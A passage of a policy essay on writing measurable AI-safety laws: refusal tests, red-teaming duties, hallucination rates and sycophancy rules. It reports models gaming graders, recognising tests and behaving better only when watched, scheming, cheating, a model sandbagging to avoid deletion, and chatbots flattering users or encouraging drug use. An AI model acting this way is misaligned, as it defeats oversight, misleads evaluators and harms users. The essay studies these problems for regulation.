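Under the official mark, more than a quarter of models at 94% would pass and about one in seven at 96% would fail. The tougher mark fails nearly all the models at 94%, but also 85% of those at 96%, which meet the limit. Only a larger sample reduces both errors. Retesting makes the official mark even easier to pass, since a 94% model that gets three attempts with fresh questions has a 63% chance of passing at least once. Drafters should therefore specify the number of attempts as well as the number of questions.

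A pass is still evidence that a company has made some effort, because a model that refuses only 85% of the questions has practically no chance of reaching 285. It is much weaker evidence about any particular danger. The bank needs only 20 questions on some of the 31 risks, so in a bank of 2,000 a model could get all 20 wrong and lose one percentage point. The 2024 version told companies to pay close attention to the gravest risks, AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help to create biological or chemical weapons, but gave no test or pass mark for any of them.

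The 2025 version also suggests that companies build a bank of risky questions, use it to improve the model and then test the model again. This is sensible, but the clause does not require fresh questions for the second test. A company that reused the old questions would mainly find out whether the model had learned them.

### Training towards the grader

Keeping the questions secret prevents a model from memorising them, but the model may still learn what graders reward. Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model may learn to do what the developer wanted, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wanted, the model behaves the same way in both cases.

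In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that had no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents saying that the grader rewarded honesty, and another copy on invented documents saying that it rewarded finishing the task. Then they gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

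The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's honesty depended far more on what it had learned about the grader than the early version's did. In coding tests, too, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others.

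These were unfinished research versions, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. But they show why adding questions may not help. If a law requires an honesty test and the grader rewards honesty, a model that gives whatever answers score well will pass as easily as an honest one. A company that needs a pass to sell its model also has a strong reason to train it towards whatever the grader rewards.

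### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell when it is being tested could pass a safety test by behaving well only then. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 AI models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which was which. The models' accuracy was equivalent to being given one of each and picking out the test between 76% and 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The newest model did best within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

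Chinese models have to meet the numeric standard. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that within a few months these models had gone from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level. The finding came from a laboratory called Neo Research and covered models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

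Testers can't rely on a model to mention that it has recognized a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that the UK institute found Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can detect more of this recognition. Anthropic found internal signs of it in about 26% of the problems in one coding test, compared with under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

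Recognising a test matters for a rule only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference to its scores, but telling it what the test was for made a large difference. The correct purpose and a false one moved scores in opposite directions.

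Other models seem to behave better when they think someone is testing them. In earlier work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, suppressing a model's reasoning about being in a test led to more covert misbehaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempted models to cheat and added one sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment with a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

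*The Evaluation Differential* gives an example of how a model can pass a test but exceed the same limit in real use. The model schemes in 5% of tests, below the limit of 10%. If it schemes 20 percentage points more often in real use, its rate there is 25%. Running more tests of the same kind would measure the 5% more precisely but would not reveal the 25%.

Averaging results from tests and real use can also hide a difference in behavior between the two. Suppose one model always behaves well in tests and always badly in use, while another behaves well half the time in both. If the two settings count equally, both models average 50%. A tester has to score the settings separately and compare them, using real tasks that resemble the test. OpenAI has begun to track this gap for its own models. A rule could require every large developer to report it, but outsiders would find the figure hard to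 check because the records of real use belong to the company.

Sometimes a test is uninformative, and a law that allows only "pass" or "fail" has no way to record that. Apollo Research found no flagrant misalignment in early versions of Opus 4.6, but the model remarked so often on being in a test that Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments, according to a passage of Anthropic's report that Ivanov quotes. According to Anthropic's later, more detailed report on Claude Mythos 5.2, signs of test awareness appeared to influence a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts from one audit. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the report gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour.

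### Abilities that testers miss

It is easier to show that a model can do something than to show that it can't, because the tester may fail to draw the ability out. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, questions that worked well on one model could do little better than guessing on another, so using the same questions for every model made some seem less able to recognise tests than they were.

A model can also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. IAPS describes a case in which a model worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself.

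A limit on dangerous abilities means little unless the rule also sets how hard testers must look for them. The rule might specify the hours of expert time, the software tools and whether testers may train the model further on the task. Someone can check afterwards that the testers followed these terms. If testers find nothing, they have shown only that this much effort did not reveal the ability, and a more skilled team might still find it.

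### Testing a model that has no single task

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic objection. A model that predicts whether borrowers will repay their loans has one task. Testers know what information it will receive, and they can compare its predictions with what past borrowers did. Another team with the same data should get the same result.

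A chatbot may write a child's story, draft a contract and debug software. It has no fixed range of uses and no single right answer to aim for, and other companies can change its behaviour with their own instructions or further training. Scores on general ability may be a poor guide to its performance on any particular job. Wang and colleagues therefore want most rules to apply to uses of AI and their consequences. They would base rules on a model's technical properties only where rules about use are impractical, the danger is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the harms.

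This is a strong objection to testing whether a model is "safe" in general. It is weaker against testing whether a model can carry out a specific kind of cyberattack with specific tools, a question that is well defined even though the model has thousands of other uses. Catastrophic risks may also meet the conditions Wang and colleagues set, since rules about use do little to deter someone planning a mass killing.

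Imperfect tests can also separate better models from worse ones. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most of its alignment measures, but worse than recent models from its more capable Opus and Mythos classes. Even a regulator that distrusts the exact scores could use such comparisons to notice a new model that is much worse than the last.

Comparing models has weaknesses too. On the 300-question refusal test, a model with a true rate of 94% would outscore one at 96% by luck about one time in nine. More seriously, a ranking is fair only if the test distorts every model's score by about the same amount. Sonnet 5 remarked on being in a test significantly more often than earlier models, so some of its improvement may come from recognising tests.

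Drafters can most safely use a fixed test as a minimum. The law can prohibit release after a bad score without treating a good score as proof that the company took enough care. Some acceptable models will fail, as OpenAI's results suggest, so the company needs a chance to show that its model behaves better in real use than in the test. The company, which has the records, would then have to explain the difference.

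## Rules that require red-teaming

A fixed test covers only the failures its designers thought of in advance. Red-teamers can find others because they follow up whatever attacks work. That is the best answer to Krishnan, who asks in Strange Loop Canon "to what end" people red-team models. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six exercises on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. In every case the testers found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

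One successful attack is enough to show a fault, which the company can then try to fix. Drafters have difficulty when they also want red-teaming to produce a numerical measure of the model's safety.

### What the legal texts demand

The best-known legal definition of AI red-teaming comes from the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Trump revoked in January 2025: "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". These flaws could include discriminatory answers and "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that this definition is broader than the usual one in computer security and does not necessarily involve an attack. The glossary of NIST, the federal standards institute, still uses the same wording under *artificial intelligence red-teaming*.

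The order told the Commerce Department to make developers of powerful models report their red-team results, using guidance that NIST would write. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report results on four subjects, such as biological weapons and self-replication, but only if they had done red-teaming on them.

California's SB 53 does not require red-teaming. In AGORA's copy of the law, a large developer must summarise the extent to which outside evaluators were involved with each new model, but it need not involve any unless its own framework promises to. The developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it has followed its framework.

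A promise in a framework can also be too vague to enforce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's framework 10% on open-ended red-teaming by outsiders. The company mentioned its "strong network" of red-teamers but did not detail their methods or commit to a process for finding new risks. The advocacy group ARI argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without mandatory outside verification, California may enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases.

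*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to conduct and document adversarial testing. *Recital 114*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, adds that providers should evaluate models particularly before their first release, using internal or independent testers "as appropriate".

The safety chapter of the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the details. Even this chapter lists red-teaming as only one of several suggested methods, although it requires signatories to do some kind of open-ended testing.

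| Subject | What signatories commit to | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough to design, run and analyse the tests | The Code offers "at least 20 business days" as an example that suits most risks and methods |
| Staff | "Adequate staffing", with technical and subject expertise | A PhD or three years' relevant work are indicative qualifications |
| Access | "Adequate access" to the model | Includes a version with the fewest safeguards, "as appropriate" |
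| Independence | Qualified outside evaluators as well as internal ones | Two exceptions |
| Samples | At least five random inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation | A firm minimum, and the AI Office can ask for more |

A company does not need outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It is also exempt if it searched early and failed to appoint anyone qualified, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

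The minimum of five samples is the firmest number in the table, but five is too few to check a score. If 2% of attacks succeed, five random samples have about a 10% chance of including a successful one. The samples mainly show the AI Office what kind of test the company ran.

### Why a low score proves little

Testers usually summarise red-teaming with an attack success rate. They take a list of harmful requests, try to get the model to comply with each, and report the share it complied with. A person or another AI model judges whether the model complied. In principle, a law could require this rate to stay below 5%.

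Suppose a model has a 2% chance of complying each time someone tries a request on the list. If testers make one attempt per request, the model's expected score is 2%. If they make ten independent attempts per request and count the request as a success when any attempt works, the expected score is 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 18%. Under a 5% limit, this model would pass with two attempts per request (4.0%) and fail with three (5.9%).

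A regulator can't use this formula to convert every company's score, because it assumes that all requests are equally likely to succeed. Another model might always comply with 2% of the requests and never with the others, so it would score 2% whether the test allowed one attempt or ten. The right number of attempts also depends on the attacker the law is meant to stop. Someone with a free account may be able to keep trying all day, unless the company suspends users who do.

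*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a published study that made this mistake. The study reported an 89% success rate for its own method and 31% for a rival, but it used the best of 392 responses per request for its own method and only one for the rival. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that two scores are comparable only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and the tests measure those quantities accurately.

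The choice of requests can undermine that accuracy, because a model that answers harmless requests in the set gets a worse score without being any more dangerous. One published set of 160 "harmful" requests includes a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues also checked the set's ten requests on political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that answering only one of them would clearly break it.

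Judges make mistakes too. In an example from the same paper, two models each comply with half the requests, and the judge is right 80% of the time about each, yet one model scores 46% and the other 60%. The judge catches 76% of the first model's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its safe answers. For the second model, it catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 30% of safe answers. False alarms are an even bigger problem when failures are rare. If a judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 3% of safe answers, a model that actually fails 2% of the time would score 4.7%.

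Results also depend on who the attackers are and what they are told to do. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. Time limits ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks, and testers ranged from lay people to licensed professionals. The researchers then had an AI attacker make 22,500 simulated attacks on five models, changing only the attacker's instructions. More attacks succeeded when the instructions described the risk very generally or very specifically than when the description was in between. Fewer succeeded when the instructions explicitly defined the harm.

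The finding about definitions is awkward for lawyers, who would normally want a definition. It is also less certain than the finding about how the risk is described. The researchers varied the risk description systematically, but they took the other features, including definitions, from only five templates, which differed in several ways at once.

A limit on attack success would also discourage companies from testing thoroughly, because the company that searched hardest for faults would be the most likely to exceed the limit and break the law. A company that hires its own red team can lower the measured rate of successful attacks by choosing inexperienced testers and giving them little time.

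### A duty that an inspector could check

A drafter can instead specify how the company must search for faults and what it must do about those it finds. The 2024 review by Feffer and colleagues ends with a list of questions to settle before, during and after a red-teaming exercise, and many of them could easily become legal duties. The draft below would apply to each serious risk before a company releases a new frontier model. Its numbers are illustrative, but 480 hours is what three people would work full time over the Code's 20 business days.

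| Part | Draft duty | What an inspector would check |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Before testing starts, the company files the risk, the model version and the testers' instructions with the regulator. Outside testers choose at least a quarter of what they test. | The filing date and the testers' own account |
| Hours | Qualified people spend at least 480 hours over at least 20 business days. The company counts automated attempts separately. | Timesheets and computer logs |
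| Independence | Outsiders with no financial interest in the result work at least a third of the hours. | Contracts and payments |
| Access | Testers can use both the release version and the version with the fewest safeguards. | Access logs |
| Records | The company keeps every attempt, answer and judge's decision for five years. | A random sample, which people judge again |
| Publication | On release, the company publishes the hours, the number of attempts per request, the main findings and any serious risks it did not test. The regulator gets the full report. | The two documents |
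| Repair | The company fixes each serious fault, and the testers who found it try again with fresh requests. If the company leaves a fault unfixed, it publishes its reasons. | Records of the fix and the retest |

The clause sets a minimum number of hours because the time spent on red-teaming varies widely. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed in 2024, crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on each task, while two companies reported six or seven months of testing before release. For the four risks that the EU's Code singles out (CBRN, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), the minimum would total 1,920 hours, roughly one person's working year. Automated attempts need to be counted separately because one engineer can launch thousands in an afternoon.

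The filing includes the testers' instructions because they affect what testers find, as the 2026 experiment by Feffer and colleagues showed. Companies often leave out such details. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, a company may announce that an outside red team found no added weapons risk above a threshold, but it almost never publishes the test procedure or the reasons for the threshold. If publishing the instructions would help attackers, the company could show them only to the regulator.

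The repair duty addresses a gap seen in the 2024 review. All six exercises uncovered problems, but none led the company to withhold the model. Companies often gave so little detail about their fixes that outsiders could not tell whether they had worked. A retest also needs enough attempts. If a fault appears in 2% of attempts, a single new attempt will probably miss it even if nothing has been fixed. By the rule of three, testers need about 150 attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is now below 2%.

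Testers need duties as well. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) recommends borrowing from cybersecurity, where red teams and the organisations they test have responsibilities to each other. A law could require testers to report every serious fault promptly through an agreed channel, and require the company to acknowledge each report.

### Whether this only rewards box-ticking

A company could meet all these duties and learn very little. It could buy 480 hours of unimaginative testing, define the risk narrowly and fix only the easy faults. Feffer and colleagues warned in 2024 that presenting red-teaming as the answer to every possible risk verges on "security theater". They found that some testers with limited time kept producing the same kind of harm because it was easy. They also cited Wood and Duggan's older warning that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one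 may share less about the weaknesses they find.

The draft reduces these problems but doesn't remove them. Outside testers choose part of the scope, so they can look where the company would rather they didn't. The law should also punish companies for failing to search, hiding results or ignoring serious faults, but never for finding a fault. If companies are punished for finding faults, testers will learn to write less down.

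Defenders of process duties can also reply that the records would help lawmakers write an outcome rule later, but this is true only if the records are detailed enough. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers often can't correct a bad comparison afterwards unless someone logged the data in fine detail. A regulator can use a record of ten attempts at each request to calculate the score for one attempt or for ten, and people can use it to check the judge's decisions, but a published summary isn't detailed enough for either.

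Two companies' scores would not be comparable if their testers had used different requests, even if both companies kept perfect records. The regulator would need a small common set of requests that every company ran with the same number of attempts and the same judge. Because these requests would be fixed, models might recognise them as a test, but the results could still give lawmakers several years of comparable data before they had to choose a limit.

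A regulator can already check whether testing took place before release, how many hours it took, who did it, which version they tested, and when the company published the findings. It can also measure some narrow outcomes, such as whether a known fault reappears in a retest or whether a new version does worse than the last one under identical conditions. It can't yet determine whether the testers were skilled enough, whether they looked in the right places, or how well the model would withstand an attacker with better ideas than theirs.

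Lawmakers therefore have good reason to require red-teaming now and to set numerical requirements for the effort and the retests, but not to set a maximum attack success rate for a model as a whole. A red-teaming requirement of this kind would largely meet Krishnan's demand for specificity but only partly meet his demand for a visible return, because a list of repaired faults doesn't show how much harm the repairs prevented.

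## Rules on hallucination and sycophancy

Krishnan also asked how anyone measures hallucination or sycophancy. Hallucination is easier to measure, because a tester can compare a model's statement about a drug dose with a reference book. To show that a model flattered someone, the tester has to know how much praise or agreement the person deserved, and people disagree about that.

### Counting false answers

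*AA-Omniscience*, by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at the testing firm Artificial Analysis, introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is meant to capture how often a model guesses when it should admit that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) defines this rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals, which leaves out every question the model got right.

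In October and November 2026, Artificial Analysis put this rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The rate excludes questions that the model answered correctly, so 59% is not the share of all questions to which GPT-6.2 Astra gives false answers.

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. The table shows three hypothetical models, each asked 100 questions. The net score, which Artificial Analysis also publishes, is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones.

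| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows a lot, often guesses | 80 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 70 |
| Knows less, seldom guesses | 40 | 12 | 48 | 20% | 28 |
| Declines everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0 |

A law that capped the hallucination rate at 25% would ban the first model and allow the second, which gives more false answers and half as many correct ones. The third would pass any cap on either measure. A similar model already exists. In June 2026, the lowest hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably declined to answer nearly every question. Any cap on false answers therefore needs a minimum for correct ones, much as China's standard limits how many legitimate questions a model may refuse.

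Real models show the same trade-off. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and answers 79% of the questions correctly. The difference implies about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions, so its hallucination rate must be around 57% (12 of the 21 questions it didn't get right). Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4%, so it gave at most four wrong answers per 100. A user may reasonably prefer Fable if they will check the answers, or Argon if they will act on them unchecked.

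A legal limit would also have to specify the test conditions. Gemini 4 Carbon's 11% was for a high-effort setting, and Artificial Analysis lists it at 4% on a medium setting. When the firm removed questions that had become too easy in October 2026, most models' net scores fell although the models hadn't changed, so a limit written for the old questions would have become stricter. Publishing some of the questions seems to have done little harm so far. Across 86 models, the average net score on the public questions was within 0.2 points of the score on the private ones.

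### Why models guess

Models guess partly because of how developers score them, as Kalai and colleagues argued for OpenAI in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 10% sure of an answer gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and risks nothing. Training a model towards high scores on such tests teaches it to guess. Legislative staff in California cited the paper in *SB 1119* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a chatbot bill.

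A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer loses *k* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1). With a penalty of one point, answering raises the model's expected score only when it is more than 50% sure. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of three points and 90% with a penalty of nine.

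This lets drafters state what they want without first agreeing on an acceptable error rate. The net score uses a penalty of one point, which suits trivia questions but is far too low for drug doses. A regulator could require developers of medical software to report their scores with a penalty of nine points or more. That would stop rewarding developers for models that guess when uncertain. It would not eliminate hallucination, because some false answers come from errors in the training data, and a model can be confidently wrong.

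### Pieces Technologies and its advertised rate

Hallucination is easier to measure when a model has one task and the tester has the material it should have relied on. For example, Artificial Analysis runs a test of legal work in which graders check each document against its sources. A document with a "material" hallucination gets no credit, however good the rest of it is. Someone still has to decide which errors are material, but lawyers are used to making that judgment.

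Pieces Technologies sold software that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General's office announced that its investigation had found the company's accuracy figures "likely inaccurate". At least four major Texas hospitals were supplying the software with patient data at the time.

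Texas relied on its general law against deceptive trade practices, which allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024). Pieces had claimed a specific error rate, so the state could check whether that claim was true without deciding how many errors are too many.

Such a claim takes far more checking to prove than to cast doubt on. By the rule of three, Pieces would have needed to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to support it with 95% confidence. At two minutes per summary, that would take one clinician about five years. But if the claim were true, an investigator who checked 1,000 summaries would have only a 1% chance of finding a severe error. Finding two would be strong evidence against the claim, as long as both sides agreed on what "severe" meant.

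The case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on the figures. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces paid nothing and denied any wrongdoing. The company told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. Under the five-year agreement, Pieces must explain the measures it advertises or have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*.

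That is a modest penalty, and other companies may have learned from the case to publish fewer numbers. The state would have had much less to disprove if a competitor had given no error rate. General deception law therefore works better alongside a duty to publish. A health regulator could require every seller of such software to state its rate of severe errors, define "severe", and disclose how many summaries people checked. The deception law would then apply to a number the company had to publish.

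EU law takes a similar approach to high-risk uses of AI. Article 15 of the AI Act sets a general principle that accuracy must be "appropriate", but it also requires providers to state in the product's instructions the level of accuracy and how they measured it. A customer or regulator can check the declared figure even if nobody can define "appropriate". Lawmakers have postponed this duty, among others, until at least December 2027.

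The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already requires companies to keep personal data accurate. It sets no acceptable error rate, so one false statement about a person can be enough for a complaint. In 2024 the privacy group noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT kept giving the wrong date of birth for a public figure and that OpenAI had not corrected it. Such an error is easy to prove but harder to fix, because a model stores patterns from its training data and has no separate record of the date for an engineer to edit.

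### A ban that no chatbot could satisfy

The California Legislature tried to impose an outcome duty on sycophancy with *AB 1064* (2025). The bill would have prohibited companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behaviours. A companion chatbot is one that simulates a lasting, human-like relationship, and the bill's definition was broad enough to include versions of ChatGPT. Most of the listed behaviours were like encouraging self-harm or having sexual conversations with a child, but the list also included "excessive sycophancy", which the bill described as putting validation of the user's beliefs, preferences or desires ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety.

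Industry groups replied that a general-purpose model could comply only by excluding everyone under 18. They called the test highly subjective and gave the example of a seven-year-old who asks ChatGPT about Santa Claus. The blogger thezvi concluded in *AI #138 Part 2* that the standard "might be outright impossible to meet" and that the lobbyists seemed to be right. The same post does accept a broad duty, since it supports letting people sue AI companies that fail to take reasonable care.

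The Santa Claus example is about vagueness, but a clearer definition would not have saved the bill. Suppose everyone agreed on what counts as excessive sycophancy, and a chatbot lapsed only once in a million conversations. If children had five million conversations with it every day, the company could foresee five lapses a day and would have to bar children from using it. This part of the law would have been easy to enforce, since a single bad transcript is good evidence of what a chatbot is capable of, but prosecutors could have enforced it against every chatbot on the market. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025 because it might unintentionally lead to a total ban on minors' use of these products.

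### The attorneys general and Adam's Law

On 9 December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked for 16 safeguards, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists in full. A few would be easy to check, such as a permanent warning on the screen where people type, or a named executive responsible for the problem. Others leave each company to decide what to test or measure. For example, the attorneys general asked for "reasonable and appropriate" tests before release, and for employees' performance reviews to be tied to safety outcomes, which the company would need a way to measure. The letter has no legal force of its own and doesn't propose a limit on sycophancy.

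The attorneys general described sycophantic answers as "dark patterns", a term that California's privacy law uses for designs that impair people's ability to choose. California legislators used that definition in their next attempt, SB 1119, and then removed it.

| Text | What it covers | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1064, vetoed in October 2025 | Putting validation ahead of accuracy or the child's safety | Offer children only chatbots that are not foreseeably capable of it |
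| SB 1119, draft of June 2026 | Validating users' wishes, with the main purpose or effect of increasing engagement, to an extent likely to impair their choices | Take measures that prevent it |
| SB 1119, signed in September 2026 | "Excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" | Take "reasonable measures" to prevent it |

Business groups had called the June definition subjective and asked for a ban on specific, identifiable conduct instead. A group representing startups considered the definition too vague to comply with and thought it might violate the constitutional right to free speech.

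The final law is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). The law's main duties begin on 1 July 2027.

Requiring "reasonable measures" makes the rule possible to follow, because a company can comply even if its chatbot occasionally lapses. "Disproportionate" is still a matter of judgement, but a court can recognise a clear case, as it does with careless driving. For example, few judges would have trouble calling praise disproportionate if a chatbot told every child that their homework essay was the finest ever written.

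The clause's more serious weakness is that it covers praise but not agreement. Suppose a 14-year-old tells a chatbot that all her friends are plotting against her, and it replies that she is right to cut them off. The reply contains no flattery, but it may do more harm than a compliment about an essay. AB 1064's definition would probably have covered this reply.

Other clauses fill part of this gap. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) also requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm, discouraging a child from taking breaks or talking to a suitable adult, simulating romantic interest, or claiming to be conscious. The chatbot also may not claim a special understanding of the child or encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support. Testers can look for most of these behaviors in transcripts and expect to agree fairly often,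 so the legislature partly met business groups' request for rules about identifiable conduct.

The penalty is up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 1,000 children could cost $5 million, five times SB 53's maximum for a single violation. Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can also sue over breaches of most of these safeguards.

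Adam's Law leaves the choice of test to the company. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, a company that allows child users must assess the risks and cite the public benchmarks it consulted. If it used only public benchmarks, it must explain why it did no other testing. This could eventually give lawmakers a useful collection of tests, but for now two companies can comply while measuring quite different things.

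### What tests of sycophancy measure

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng et al., 2026) compared 11 models with people. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the models validated users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often, on average, than a crowd of people did. After a single conversation with a sycophantic AI, participants were less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, and more convinced that they were right. Users also trusted sycophantic models more and wanted to use them again.

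The 49% is a relative increase, so it doesn't directly give a drafter a pass mark. Models would approve in about 60 cases out of 100 if people approved in 40, but in only about 3 if people approved in 2, which is much less alarming. A rule that models must not approve more often than people do would also have to specify which people, because strangers on the internet may judge a quarrel more harshly than a friend or a therapist would.

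The finding about trust weakens Krishnan's view that sycophancy is an ordinary engineering problem that companies must solve to make a good product. That view is plausible for hallucination, at least when customers notice the errors. But if people prefer a chatbot that takes their side, a company can lose customers by fixing sycophancy. Competition therefore offers less protection against mild agreement that users enjoy, though it does seem to correct flattery that is bad enough to annoy them. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew part of an update to its GPT-4o model four days after release, following complaints that it was overly flattering. One user told the model that they had stopped taking medication and were having a spiritual awakening, and it replied that it was proud of them.

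The California Legislature describes an experiment by Williams and colleagues with a fictional taxi driver, Pedro, who was trying to give up methamphetamine but was thinking of using it to stay alert at work. The chatbot told him to take "a small hit" to get through the week. The experiment examined how a chatbot may behave when it has information about a user's habits and weaknesses, so a test without that information could miss the problem entirely. Results can also depend heavily on wording within a single test, as the UK AI Security Institute's work on sycophancy showed.

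There is little reason to expect these tests to rank models in the same order. A model might refuse to encourage drug use and still side with every user who describes an argument with a colleague. None of the tests measures the disproportionate praise that Adam's Law prohibits, so a good score on any of them would be weak evidence that a model complies with that clause.

A narrower test could avoid the question of how much agreement a person deserves. The tester would describe a quarrel between two flatmates to the model in two separate conversations, with the same facts but a different flatmate asking. If the model tells each of them that the other is entirely to blame, at least one answer is wrong, and the tester doesn't need to know which. A regulator could test every large chatbot on 500 such quarrels and publish how often each one gave contradictory answers.

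Two competent testers using the same quarrels and the same grader should get similar results. A model could pass by never giving an opinion, so the regulator would also have to count evasive answers. The test would miss flattery that doesn't involve taking sides, and developers would soon train their models to pass it. The test is therefore a poor basis for a legal maximum, but a reasonable one for requiring companies to publish their results. As with Pieces, a company that misreported its own figure would then risk liability under ordinary deception law.

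### Timers and reminders

Several states have chosen duties that are much easier to check. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires companion chatbots to remind users known to be minors, at least every three hours, that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Washington will require hourly reminders for minors, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*. Oregon's law also requires companies to prevent chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts about a dozen states that had enacted companion-chatbot laws by mid-2026.

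A three-hour reminder is a fully measurable target. A tester can open an account as a 15-year-old, keep talking and check whether the reminder appears on time. The target is also verifiable, because the tester needs nothing from the company.

The reminder does little about sycophancy, though. Cheng and colleagues found effects after a single conversation, which could easily end before the first reminder appears. The reminder also repeats what many users already know. A review by Fraser and colleagues, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, found that users are often fully aware that a chatbot is not a person and still find the relationship meaningful. Minnesota's attorney general similarly reported that chatbots' design gives a misleading sense of humanness despite such reminders. Reminding a teenager that the chatbot is artificial also doesn't reveal that its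 advice was one-sided.

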